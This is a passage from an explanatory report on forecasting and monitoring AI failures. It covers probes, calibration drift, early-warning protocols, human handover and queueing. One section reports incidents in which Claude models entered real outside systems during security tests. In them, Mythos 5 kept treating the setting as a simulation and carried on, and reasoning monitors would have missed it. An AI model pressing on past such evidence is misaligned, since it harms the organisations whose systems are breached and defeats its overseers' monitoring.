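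How well a probe transfers to new datasets also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness kept 81% of its advantage over a simple baseline on new datasets when used with a Llama model, but lost all of it with Gemma and Qwen models.

### Distance from familiar inputs

A distance score requires no record of successes and failures. Software turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how far that embedding is from those of familiar inputs. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), where x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the familiar ones, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they spread in each direction. If the familiar embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in a second, uncorrelated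 direction, a shift of 0.5 from the average gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

The training data of a commercial language model is usually secret and covers much of the internet, so an operator can rarely measure how far a new task is from it. A practical alternative is to measure how far the task is from those on which the operator has tested the model. If the distance is large, the success rate measured in those tests may not apply to the new task.

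A task's embedding distance from the test set is a poor predictor of whether the model will fail on that task, as with altered pixels and reworded problems. A request to solve Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks may have almost the same embedding as the much easier 3-disk version, while an easy question in an unusual format may be far from everything in the test set.

Monitoring inputs is more useful for noticing a change in a stream of tasks than for flagging a single unusual task. If the average input shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, no single task will look odd, but the average of 100 independent tasks has a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is three standard errors and easy to detect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list this kind of monitoring among the methods engineers can borrow from industrial quality control. They warn that real inputs often depend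 on one another. Fifty similar requests from one customer carry much less information than fifty from different customers, and can set off a false alarm.

### Calibration when the tasks change

Distribution shift can ruin a score's calibration even if it leaves the ranking intact. The effect can be large. In the collections that Jafar and colleagues used, Gemma-3-4B failed 6% of the test questions in MedRedQA, a set of patients' questions from an online forum, and 72% in OpenMedQA, which contains many exam questions.

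Suppose a warning score has the same distribution among successes in both collections, and the same distribution among failures. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure at a given score are then the base odds (the odds before anyone sees the score) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the score. The base odds are 8 to 122 for MedRedQA's forum questions and 93 to 37 for OpenMedQA's exam questions, about 38 times as high. An operator who set a threshold at a 2.5% risk of failure on MedRedQA would therefore let through OpenMedQA answers with a risk of up to 50%.

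If only the base rate has changed, the operator can correct the forecasts by grading a small sample of new tasks. Twenty tasks are enough to distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 72% one. The terminal tasks were an easier case because the models lowered their forecasts when the tasks became harder. Subtracting the overconfidence measured on the easier benchmark would have left an average error of 2 to 3 points on the harder one, though forecasts for individual tasks could still be far off. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination got modestly worse as tasks became harder, with large differences between models.

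Adjusting a probe's scores for a new base rate does not correct a bad ranking. When Jafar and colleagues trained a probe on OpenMedQA and applied it to HealthCareMagic, a set of online consultations, its AUROC was 0.38. It tended to assign higher risk to correct answers than to incorrect ones, so an operator who used its warnings to decide what a doctor should check first would often have sent correct answers ahead of incorrect ones.

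## Warning during a task, early enough to act

A forecast made before a task starts can't account for problems that arise during it, such as a broken tool or an early mistake that spoils later steps. A monitor that reads the model's output or activations during the task can use evidence of these problems. Its alarm leaves time to prevent a failure only if it comes before the onset, the step or token at which the failure begins.

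### Classifying, detecting and warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a monitor can do. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder at step 30 of a 50-step task.

| Job | Question | Alarm | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Is a failure about to begin? | Step 28 | Prevent the deletion |
| Failure detection | Is a failure under way? | Step 31 | Stop the agent and restore the folder from a backup |
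| Response classification | Did the finished task fail? | After step 50 | Reject the work |

Researchers usually score monitors by AUROC over whole responses. This uses only each response's highest score and ignores where it occurred, so it can miss large differences in how early a monitor warns. De Negri and colleagues showed this by rearranging one probe's scores within each response in two ways. Both gave an AUROC of 0.9991, but the first alarm came before the failure began in 2% of flagged failures when they kept only the highest score, and in 96% when they shuffled the scores at random.

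Hospitals have had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on predictions made before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Part of the model's higher overall score probably came from records of what doctors already suspected.

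### How PREWARN scores an alarm

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol called PREWARN for any failure with an identifiable onset. They tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its token limit. For each of 3,630 prompts, three small open models each wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens.

The protocol requires an onset for every failure. Claude Sonnet 5 read each response that hit the limit and quoted the place where any loop began, and human reviewers checked these labels in the test data. The onset is the first token of the first pass through the loop, when a reader could not yet tell that the text would repeat. A rule that looks for repeated text can therefore rarely give a warning before a loop starts, although it can detect the loop later.

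The operator then chooses an error budget β, such as false alarms on at most 5% of healthy responses. Using a separate set of validation responses, software finds the lowest threshold that satisfies

(healthy responses with at least one alarm) / (all healthy responses) ≤ β

and keeps that threshold for the test. The budget applies to whole responses because false alarms compound. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an agent's steps, independently of one another, it will raise a false alarm in 87% of healthy 200-step runs. To keep that share at 5%, it could flag only about 0.026% of healthy steps.

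Finally, the monitor runs on the test responses with its threshold fixed, and software compares each first alarm with the onset. If the onset is at token o and the first alarm at token α, the lead time is o − α, which is negative if the alarm comes late. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures with a positive lead time. Readers need the detection rate too, because a monitor that flags only one failure in a hundred, but flags it early, has an early-warning rate of 100%.

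### A nearly perfect score with no warning

The table gives early-warning rates at a 5% budget. One kind of probe reads the model's activations as they are. The other uses small trained add-ons in the layers below it, which make the signal easier to read but require running the text through those layers a second time.

| Monitor | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
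| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best rule based on repeated text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Probe with add-ons | 72% | 58% | 39% |

The length rule raises an alarm on the last token of any response that reaches the limit. Every loop in the study reached the limit and almost every healthy response stopped sooner, so the rule's AUROC was about 0.999 on all three models. This was the highest of any monitor on Llama and Mistral. The median alarm came about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began, when no tokens were left to generate.

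On Apertus and Llama, the probes' median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. At 50 tokens a second, that gives software enough time to stop the model, but three to five seconds is too short for a person to read the text and decide. On Mistral, the median alarm came 44 to 108 tokens after the loop had begun. The probes flagged about the same share of tokens just before a loop as they did much earlier, so Mistral's activations may contain little sign of a loop until it starts. The probes still caught 99% of Mistral's loops.

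The good results on Apertus and Llama depend on the budget and the prompts. With a 1% budget, no probe on any model warned before the loop began in more than 43% of the loops it flagged. On programming and medical prompts from sources left out of training, the simpler probe's early-warning rate fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The probes may also be partly detecting response length, because loops on Apertus and Llama typically began after the point where a healthy response would have ended. Nobody has yet published PREWARN results for a leading model, or for failures such as a wrong turn in a long software task.

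### How many alarms are worth acting on

Failures are often rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 3% of 10,000 responses fail, and a monitor catches every failure but also flags 5% of the healthy responses. It raises 300 true alarms and 485 false ones, so 38% of its alarms are correct. If only half of the true alarms come before the failure begins, 150 leave time to prevent it.

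Of the 635 alarms an operator receives when nothing has visibly gone wrong, 150 (24%) are true. Acting on all of them is worthwhile only if preventing a failure does more than 3.2 times as much good as a needless interruption does harm, and the threshold is higher if the intervention doesn't always work. This condition is easy to meet when the response is short and software can regenerate it, but much harder to meet when each false alarm stops an agent that has been working for hours.

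The false-alarm budget determines how many more false alarms come with each extra correct warning. The table applies the simpler Apertus probe's results to the same 10,000 responses, assuming the probe raises exactly as many false alarms as its budget allows.

| False-alarm budget | Warnings before the onset | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 126 | 97 |
| 5% | 197 | 485 |
| 10% | 225 | 970 |

Going from 1% to 5% adds 71 early warnings, with five or six extra false alarms for each one. Going from 5% to 10% adds only 28 more, with about 17 extra false alarms for each.

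The same calculation applies to detectors with long reported lead times. De Negri and colleagues describe another loop detector with lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens, around ten times those of their own probes. It gave early alarms on 64% to 76% of loops but also flagged 24% to 34% of healthy responses. Among 10,000 responses with 300 failures, it would give roughly 190 to 230 early warnings and 2,300 to 3,300 false alarms. The two studies define the onset of a loop differently, so their lead times are only roughly comparable.

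A late alarm can still be valuable. Stopping a loop 100 tokens after it starts saves thousands of tokens, and restoring a deleted folder may take a minute. Early warning is worth the false alarms mainly when the first wrong step does irreversible damage.

### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Unlike a loop, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem may not begin at an identifiable token. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, asked instead when a failure becomes predictable. They measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, for example by how close the probabilities of the two most likely tokens were. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the average and peak uncertainty over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and compared it with one that used the whole response.

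The study covered 23 combinations of model and question set, some of them split by difficulty. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the questions covered mathematics, science and programming. In 14 combinations, the classifier's predictions were best partway through the response and got worse as it saw more text. Thoria and colleagues call these failures committed, because the model seems to settle on a wrong approach early and then carry it out with confidence. In the other nine, which they call persistent, predictions were generally best when the classifier saw the whole response.

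A single alarm rule works badly for both models that show signs of failure only early in a task and models that show them throughout. Suppose a model's average uncertainty over the first 400 tokens is 0.8 when it is going to fail and 0.4 when it is going to succeed, and that it is 0.2 in both cases for the next 1,600 tokens. The difference between the running averages falls from 0.4 after 400 tokens to 0.08 after 2,000. A monitor for this model should settle on its final score early, before later tokens shrink the difference. If a failing model is instead slightly more uncertain from start to finish, the difference stays the same while random variation averages out. Using 2,000 tokens instead of 400 then reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.2, if the tokens are independent. Waiting makes that alarm more accurate but leaves less time to intervene.

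The predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations, but the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than it seems from that figure. The researchers classified a combination as committed only if an early window beat the whole response, so all 14 committed cases were bound to fit. They also picked the best of several windows, which favors the early ones by chance. In most committed cases, the confidence interval for the early window's advantage included zero, and the pooled advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

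Thoria and colleagues tested whether comparing repeated answers helps predict failure, using three models and 15 answers per question. Agreement among the answers predicted failure far better than token uncertainty did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42 on the same scale, even for Gemma4-31B, whose failures they had classified as committed. This is unexpected because committed failures, like other consistent errors, should be hard to catch by comparing answers. Combining the two signals raised the score by 0.03 to 0.05, though with only 198 questions this could be chance. An operator who can generate several answers per question should probably do so, and test on past failures whether an early or a late reading of uncertainty adds anything.

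### Slower recovery before an ecological collapse

Ecologists have looked for a warning that would work without any record of past failures. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the main candidate, **critical slowing down**. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, even while their average condition still looks normal.

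Let y be a system's deviation from its usual state. In a simple model of repeated disturbances,

yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + σεₙ

where εₙ is random noise with a variance of 1, σ is the size of the disturbances and a is the share of the deviation left over from one measurement to the next. If the system recovers at rate r and the measurements are Δt apart, a = e^(−rΔt). The variance of y is σ²/(1 − a²). At the tipping point r reaches zero, so a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

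| Share left over, a | Measurements until half the deviation has gone | Variance of y ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can therefore look for slower recovery, larger fluctuations, or a higher correlation between successive measurements, since that correlation equals a.

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) reports these signs in yeast. Yeast cells digest sucrose outside their walls and share the resulting sugar, so a population that gets too sparse dies out. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sucrose, which has the same effect as a high death rate. Diluting the yeast more than about 1,600-fold a day killed every population.

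The researchers followed at least 46 populations at each dilution for five days. As the dilution approached the tipping point, the relative size of the fluctuations more than quadrupled, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution of around 1,000, well before the collapse. In another test, one day of salty medium did no lasting harm to populations at low dilutions but wiped out previously stable populations at higher ones.

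The theory applies to a system that returns to a steady state after small disturbances and whose conditions worsen more slowly than it recovers. It gives no warning of a large, sudden shock. Scheffer and colleagues add that the same signs tend to appear before a harmless change, when a system is merely sensitive in some range of conditions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed later work and concluded that some abrupt shifts come without slowing down, and that the signs are statistically hard to detect even when they exist. Results outside the laboratory are mixed. One recent field test found that slowing recovery in hive temperature did not give early warnings that could be acted on (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, 2026).

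### Looking for slowing down in AI agents

No one seems to have published a test for critical slowing down in AI models in use. The theory doesn't apply to a model that answers separate questions, because a disturbance to one answer has no effect on the next. It could apply to an agent that keeps notes or edits files over many steps, since such an agent can drift off course and correct itself.

*World Model Science* (2026) comes fairly close to a test of critical slowing down. In its experiments, agents on long tasks made errors that clustered more than independent errors would. Slow recovery would produce such clusters, but so can a single wrong entry in an agent's notes, at any load. Evidence of critical slowing down would have to show that recovery takes longer as the load approaches the boundary. The two-step lead that Song and Cai found before an agent's first invalid action isn't such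 evidence either, because the agent's record is already wrong by then.

Studies of training have found different warning signs. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents whose performance collapsed during reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A warning rule fixed using four collapses was tested on three others and flagged them 73, 53 and 13 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. One of the rule's conditions was a fall in entropy, meaning the model's choices had become less varied. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) also reports falling entropy before visible decline, in models trained repeatedly on generated data. Entropy and the variance in Scheffer's theory are different quantities, but these results suggest that a monitor that looks only for more variable behavior could miss a model that is becoming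 too uniform.

A direct test on agents would be simple to design. Researchers could put a small, harmless error into an agent's notes, count the steps until the agent corrects it, and repeat the test at increasing loads. If the recovery time rose well before the success rate fell, operators could use it to gauge remaining capacity without relying on the model's stated confidence.

A single run would be much less informative. With n measurements, the standard error of an estimate of a is about √((1 − a²)/n). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between two stretches of 40 steps each, the difference has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily produce it. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by growing dozens of identical populations. An operator could do the same with many runs of the same agent, but only if the load rises gradually. If an agent moves straight from an easy subtask to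 one far beyond its competence, there is no slowing down to detect beforehand.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

A deployed system can also get worse over months as its surroundings change. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment, while nobody retrained them or changed their alarm thresholds. The table gives each measure before deployment, in the first six months, and after that.

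| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on a ward | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: risk of complications, from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the event about 73% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have it about 17% of the time.

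In the first six months, the slope fell by 0.11 on average and the AUROC by 0.02. The two measures are on different scales, so the larger fall in slope does not by itself show that calibration decayed first. The confidence intervals are better evidence, since for System A they show a clear early fall in slope but are consistent with no change in AUROC. System D is a partial exception, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four systems.

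A small change in routine can spoil a system's calibration while leaving its ranking of patients intact. For example, if a laboratory starts to report results later, the system may underestimate every patient's risk but still give the sickest patients the highest scores. A hospital that tracks only AUROC would miss this, and a fixed alarm threshold would catch fewer of the patients who need help.

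A hospital can't measure calibration or AUROC until it knows what happened to its patients, which took between a day and eight weeks depending on the system. It can see missing or late input data immediately. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse in all four systems when more inputs were missing, whereas changes in patients' demographics had little connection with it. The missing data sometimes appeared before calibration declined and sometimes at the same time, so they are a prompt sign of trouble but don't reliably predict it. The study comes from a single organization, and none of the four systems is described as a language model.

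Two other clinical studies show parts of this pattern. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from a different area rather than a later period. Its AUROC stayed near 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.30, and only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a system that the US Veterans Health Administration used to find patients at high risk of hospitalization or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the system increasingly missed high-risk patients and flagged low-risk ones, with marked changes during the COVID-19 pandemic. One cause was that hospitalizations and deaths fell, which made true alarms rarer, as in the base-rate example.

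### When a model explains away the evidence

Signs that conditions have changed help little if the model sees but discounts them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

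The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and carried on. When Anthropic showed single results from the run to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to identify the system as real. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and at first concluded that it was a replica. It later corrected itself and stopped, but it continued in most reruns started from points in the same record.

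In July, Anthropic assumed that the models believed their own statements that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that their reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. Failing to notice the change explains only part of what happened, because Mythos 5 usually went ahead even when Anthropic edited the record to make the real setting clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

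These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so there was time to raise an alarm. But a monitor that relies on the model's account can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic found that its monitors for reading the models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. In later tests, monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Checking the network connection before each test would not have relied on the model's judgment, and could have revealed the mistake before the first action.

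## Handing over control when the AI reaches its limit

An independent check can stop an agent at its limit, but the task is still unfinished. Someone or something else has to complete it or leave it in a safe state.

| Response | What it achieves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Avoids a wrong answer | A harmless way to leave the task undone |
| Fall back to a simpler mode | Completes part of the task | A mode that still works under the current conditions, and time to switch to it |
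| Call another model | Makes a new attempt | A model that succeeds where the first one fails |
| Ask a person | Brings in outside judgment | Someone with the time, skill and information to judge the case |

Abstaining and falling back are forms of graceful degradation, while handing over to another model or a person can extend performance past the AI's limit. None of these responses is safe in every setting. For example, a chatbot that declines a question does little harm, but a self-driving car that stops in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it.

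### What a handover gains

Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right. A warning score flags 150 tasks, of which the AI would get 80 right and 70 wrong. Another model of similar ability solves 90% of those 80 tasks but only 20% of the 70, because it shares many of the first system's weaknesses. A person solves 80% of each group.

| What happens to the 150 flagged tasks | Right | Wrong | Undone |
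|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does them anyway | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| The AI abstains | 820 | 30 | 150 |
| Another model does them | 906 | 94 | 0 |
| A person does them | 940 | 60 | 0 |

The person adds 40 correct results despite being less accurate than the AI overall, because a helper only has to beat the AI's 53% success rate on the flagged tasks. The second model barely does. Abstaining raises the accuracy of the answers given from 90% to 96%, but a developer who reports only the 96% leaves out the 150 people who got no answer.

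Robots need a fallback that is safe in the middle of a movement. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* adds a guard that intervenes when a robot's control model is too uncertain. The paper warns that operators may rely too heavily on the guard and that its uncertainty estimates may be less reliable in situations missing from its training data. It also recommends that people nearby be able to see when the robot changes mode.

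The 40 extra correct results depend on the assumptions that the AI's own answer doesn't sway the person and that the person has time for all 150 tasks. Research on human-machine teams gives reasons to doubt both.

### Testing people and AI together

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found little research or guidance on how to test teams of people and AI at the edge of the AI's competence. A group at Ohio State University had started developing such a method in 2020. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as a way to evaluate people and a machine as one system under increasing challenge.

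Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes a test in which people work through cases with and without an AI. The testers choose cases that range from routine to very difficult, including some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it is badly wrong. They then plot performance against difficulty in what is called an extensibility plot or joint performance graph. According to *JAT*, these graphs show how a team trades efficiency against accuracy as difficulty rises, and where its performance may collapse.

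The plot resembles a success curve, but it describes the pair. Here is an invented example.

| Cases | Share of all cases | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 75% right | 90% right |
| Hard | 15% | 70% right | 75% right |
| Hardest | 5% | 60% right | 40% right |

On average, the AI raises accuracy from about 74% to 85%. A buyer who saw only these averages would miss that it also makes the team more brittle. Accuracy with the AI drops by 50 points from the routine cases to the hardest, compared with 15 points for people alone.

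Morey and Rayo designed the method partly to predict performance on cases nobody has tested. Extending a line beyond the last tested case works if performance keeps declining at a similar rate, but it can't predict a sudden drop, just as nobody could have predicted GLM-4.7's collapse at 256,000 tokens from its score at 128,000. The horizontal axis is also a problem, because cases that are hard for the AI may be easy for people.

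### When the prediction misleads a nurse

Morey, Rayo and Woods used the method in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. They describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient. Higher concern for emergencies and lower concern for other patients counted as better performance.

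Every participant saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Some cases included no AI help, while others included a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are relative to how well people without AI distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose people without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline removes it, and a 120% decline reverses it, so that patients who are not in danger cause slightly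 more concern than those who are.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone helped or harmed in a similar way to predictions, but less. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

This result matches a scale of assertiveness that Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, based on earlier research. Displays that highlight data are among the least assertive, those that make recommendations are in the middle, and those that take over from the user are at the top. They advise designers to weigh the benefit of a more assertive display against the damage it does when it is wrong.

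The most damaging cases were ones that people could handle without AI. AI Frontiers reports that the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants without AI found easy, and that participants consistently misjudged those cases once they saw a misleading prediction. These are cases where a hospital might expect the nurse to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were right, and the researchers don't attribute the errors to lack of effort.

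The same effect would remove more than half of the gain from asking a person in the example of 1,000 tasks. If the reviewer sees the AI's answers, and as a result gets right 95% of the 80 tasks the AI got right but only 30% of the 70 it got wrong, the total correct is 917 instead of 940. A reviewer who made an initial judgment before seeing the AI's answer might keep more of the gain, though the nurse study did not include that arrangement.

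The study does not show that AI assistance is harmful on balance. If nine in ten predictions were of the best kind and one were of the worst, judgments would improve by about 43% on average, using the midpoint of each range. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much harm the misleading tenth causes. The study's ten cases covered a wide range of AI performance, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its own system will mislead.

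Most participants were students, and they judged old cases on a screen, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. Evidence from working wards is scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) found 13 reports on AI agents in nursing that met its criteria, and only two evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

### Late transfers of control in the cockpit

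A nurse who reads a prediction is already making the decision, but a pilot often has to take control from automation that has been flying the aircraft for hours. The National Academies list the time a person needs to take over, called out-of-the-loop recovery time, as a common measure of how well a team copes beyond the AI's limits. An alarm that comes 5 seconds before control is lost is early by the measures used for AI monitors, but too late for a pilot who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation.

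In their re-analysis of eighteen aircraft incidents and accidents in Woods's slides, Rayo and colleagues (2025) also found that difficulties in managing automation can lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". Several of their other findings help explain why.

- An automated system can compensate for a fault in another one, and in doing so move the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew finds it harder to recover.
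- Crews may not know which system controls what, and changes in the automation's settings can be hidden or poorly communicated.
- A flood of alerts can hide the one that matters, and a false alert can prompt the crew to do the wrong thing.
- Automation can misbehave during the busiest parts of a flight, when the crew has less time to diagnose the problem than they expect.

Suppose an autopilot keeps an aircraft level by correcting for a growing imbalance, such as ice building up on one wing, and the correction uses another 5% of its available range every minute. If the autopilot alerts the pilots at 70%, they have six minutes to work out what is wrong and can take over gradually. If it disconnects at 100% with no earlier alert, they must apply the full correction immediately, with no time to work out the cause. This kind of failure, in which the aircraft flies level until the autopilot can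 no longer compensate, is called decompensation.

Sometimes the automation does not give up control at all. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it. Two aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Jalaeian and colleagues recommend displays that always show the automation's current mode, its goal and what will make it change modes. People should also be able to increase their involvement gradually, and their other work must leave them time to do so. Otherwise an organization will hold them responsible for actions they had no chance to control.

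Their final recommendation is that a display should reveal when the automation has misinterpreted a situation, even if the automation has not detected the error. One way is to show its interpretation next to independent data. For Anthropic's agents, a panel could have shown the model's interpretation that it was in a simulation next to the actual state of the network connection. The nurse study suggests a limit to this approach, since contrary data on the same screen did little to offset a bold prediction. The recommendations come from a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, and Jalaeian and colleagues say the recommendations still need empirical evaluation. *EDGE*, a program at the US defense research agency DARPA, similarly aims to develop ways to create and test interfaces that tell operators enough to adapt a system in abnormal situations.

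The re-analysis can't show whether automation makes flying safer, because a sample of incidents and accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented trouble. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a study of 496 incidents from NASA's reporting system, reports that accident rates are falling and pilots mostly rate automation favorably. It also reports that in critical situations automation can add to pilots' mental workload and reduce their awareness of what is happening. Handovers are most likely in those situations.

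### How reviewers saturate

Even a skilled and independent reviewer can help only if they reach the case in time. Suppose the AI in the earlier example processes 1,000 tasks every three hours, so its 150 flagged tasks arrive at 50 an hour, and one reviewer can handle 60 an hour. A queue still forms because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one person handles them in order at an average rate μ. Handling times vary randomly around their average, following an exponential distribution. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is then

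W = 1/(μ − λ)

| Share of tasks flagged | Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 25 | 42% | 1.7 minutes |
| 15% | 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 17.1% | 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 17.7% | 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 18% | 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Doubling the requests from 25 to 50 an hour adds about four minutes to the wait. Going from 50 to 57 adds another 14 minutes, and at 60 the queue grows without limit.

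A short surge can also cause a long delay. If requests rise to 120 an hour for two hours, the backlog grows to about 120, and the last person to ask waits two hours. When the rate returns to 50, the reviewer reduces the backlog by only 10 requests an hour and needs 12 hours to clear it. A second reviewer who joins 15 minutes into the surge keeps the backlog at around 15, and it is gone within a quarter of an hour of the surge's end, compared with about an hour and 40 minutes if the second reviewer joins only when the surge is over. Woods emphasizes acting before saturation for this reason.

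Such surges are likely because the cases beyond an AI's limits often have a common cause. If a thousand cars need help for unrelated reasons, their requests arrive at a fairly steady rate, but if a single event confuses all of them, the requests arrive together, when the staff may be dealing with the same event.

### Robotaxis in a power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they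 added to the congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarized a public hearing on the outage in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the first-responder hotline. One response to the city took almost an hour.

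This account fits the queueing model well. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, as the model predicts for a team with spare capacity. That success was weak evidence that the procedure would work in a larger outage, because delays stay short until the staff are almost fully occupied. The wait for the hotline also fits the model, if the same people or systems handled both kinds of request.

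The account can't confirm the model's numbers. If each of the 1,500 stalled cars had needed one minute of a person's attention, the work would have taken 50 people half an hour, or five people five hours. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic. The gridlock would also have delayed some cars no matter how quickly staff responded.

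Waymo adopted the confirmation procedure as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The company's main remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", with fewer requests. In the model, cutting requests from 120 an hour to 50 does as much to prevent a growing queue as more than doubling the staff, and costs less. But it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on discrimination, meaning how well the cars' uncertainty distinguishes the crossings where a person would have corrected them from the rest.

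A fallback that needs no human answer would also help. During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If the cars had parked automatically after, say, two minutes without a reply, fewer would have waited in traffic lanes. But each car would need to find a free place to park on a crowded street. Waymo also told the hearing that it had begun to sort problems by priority and had given hotline staff more training. Sorting doesn't shorten the average queue, but it can move a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front.

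### A good crash record and a freeway ban

In his December 2025 slides, Woods argues that AI developers overestimate their algorithms' competence and underestimate the anomalies, exceptions and surprises of the real world. He adds that people delegate more authority to more capable machines, so the machines do more damage when they misbehave.

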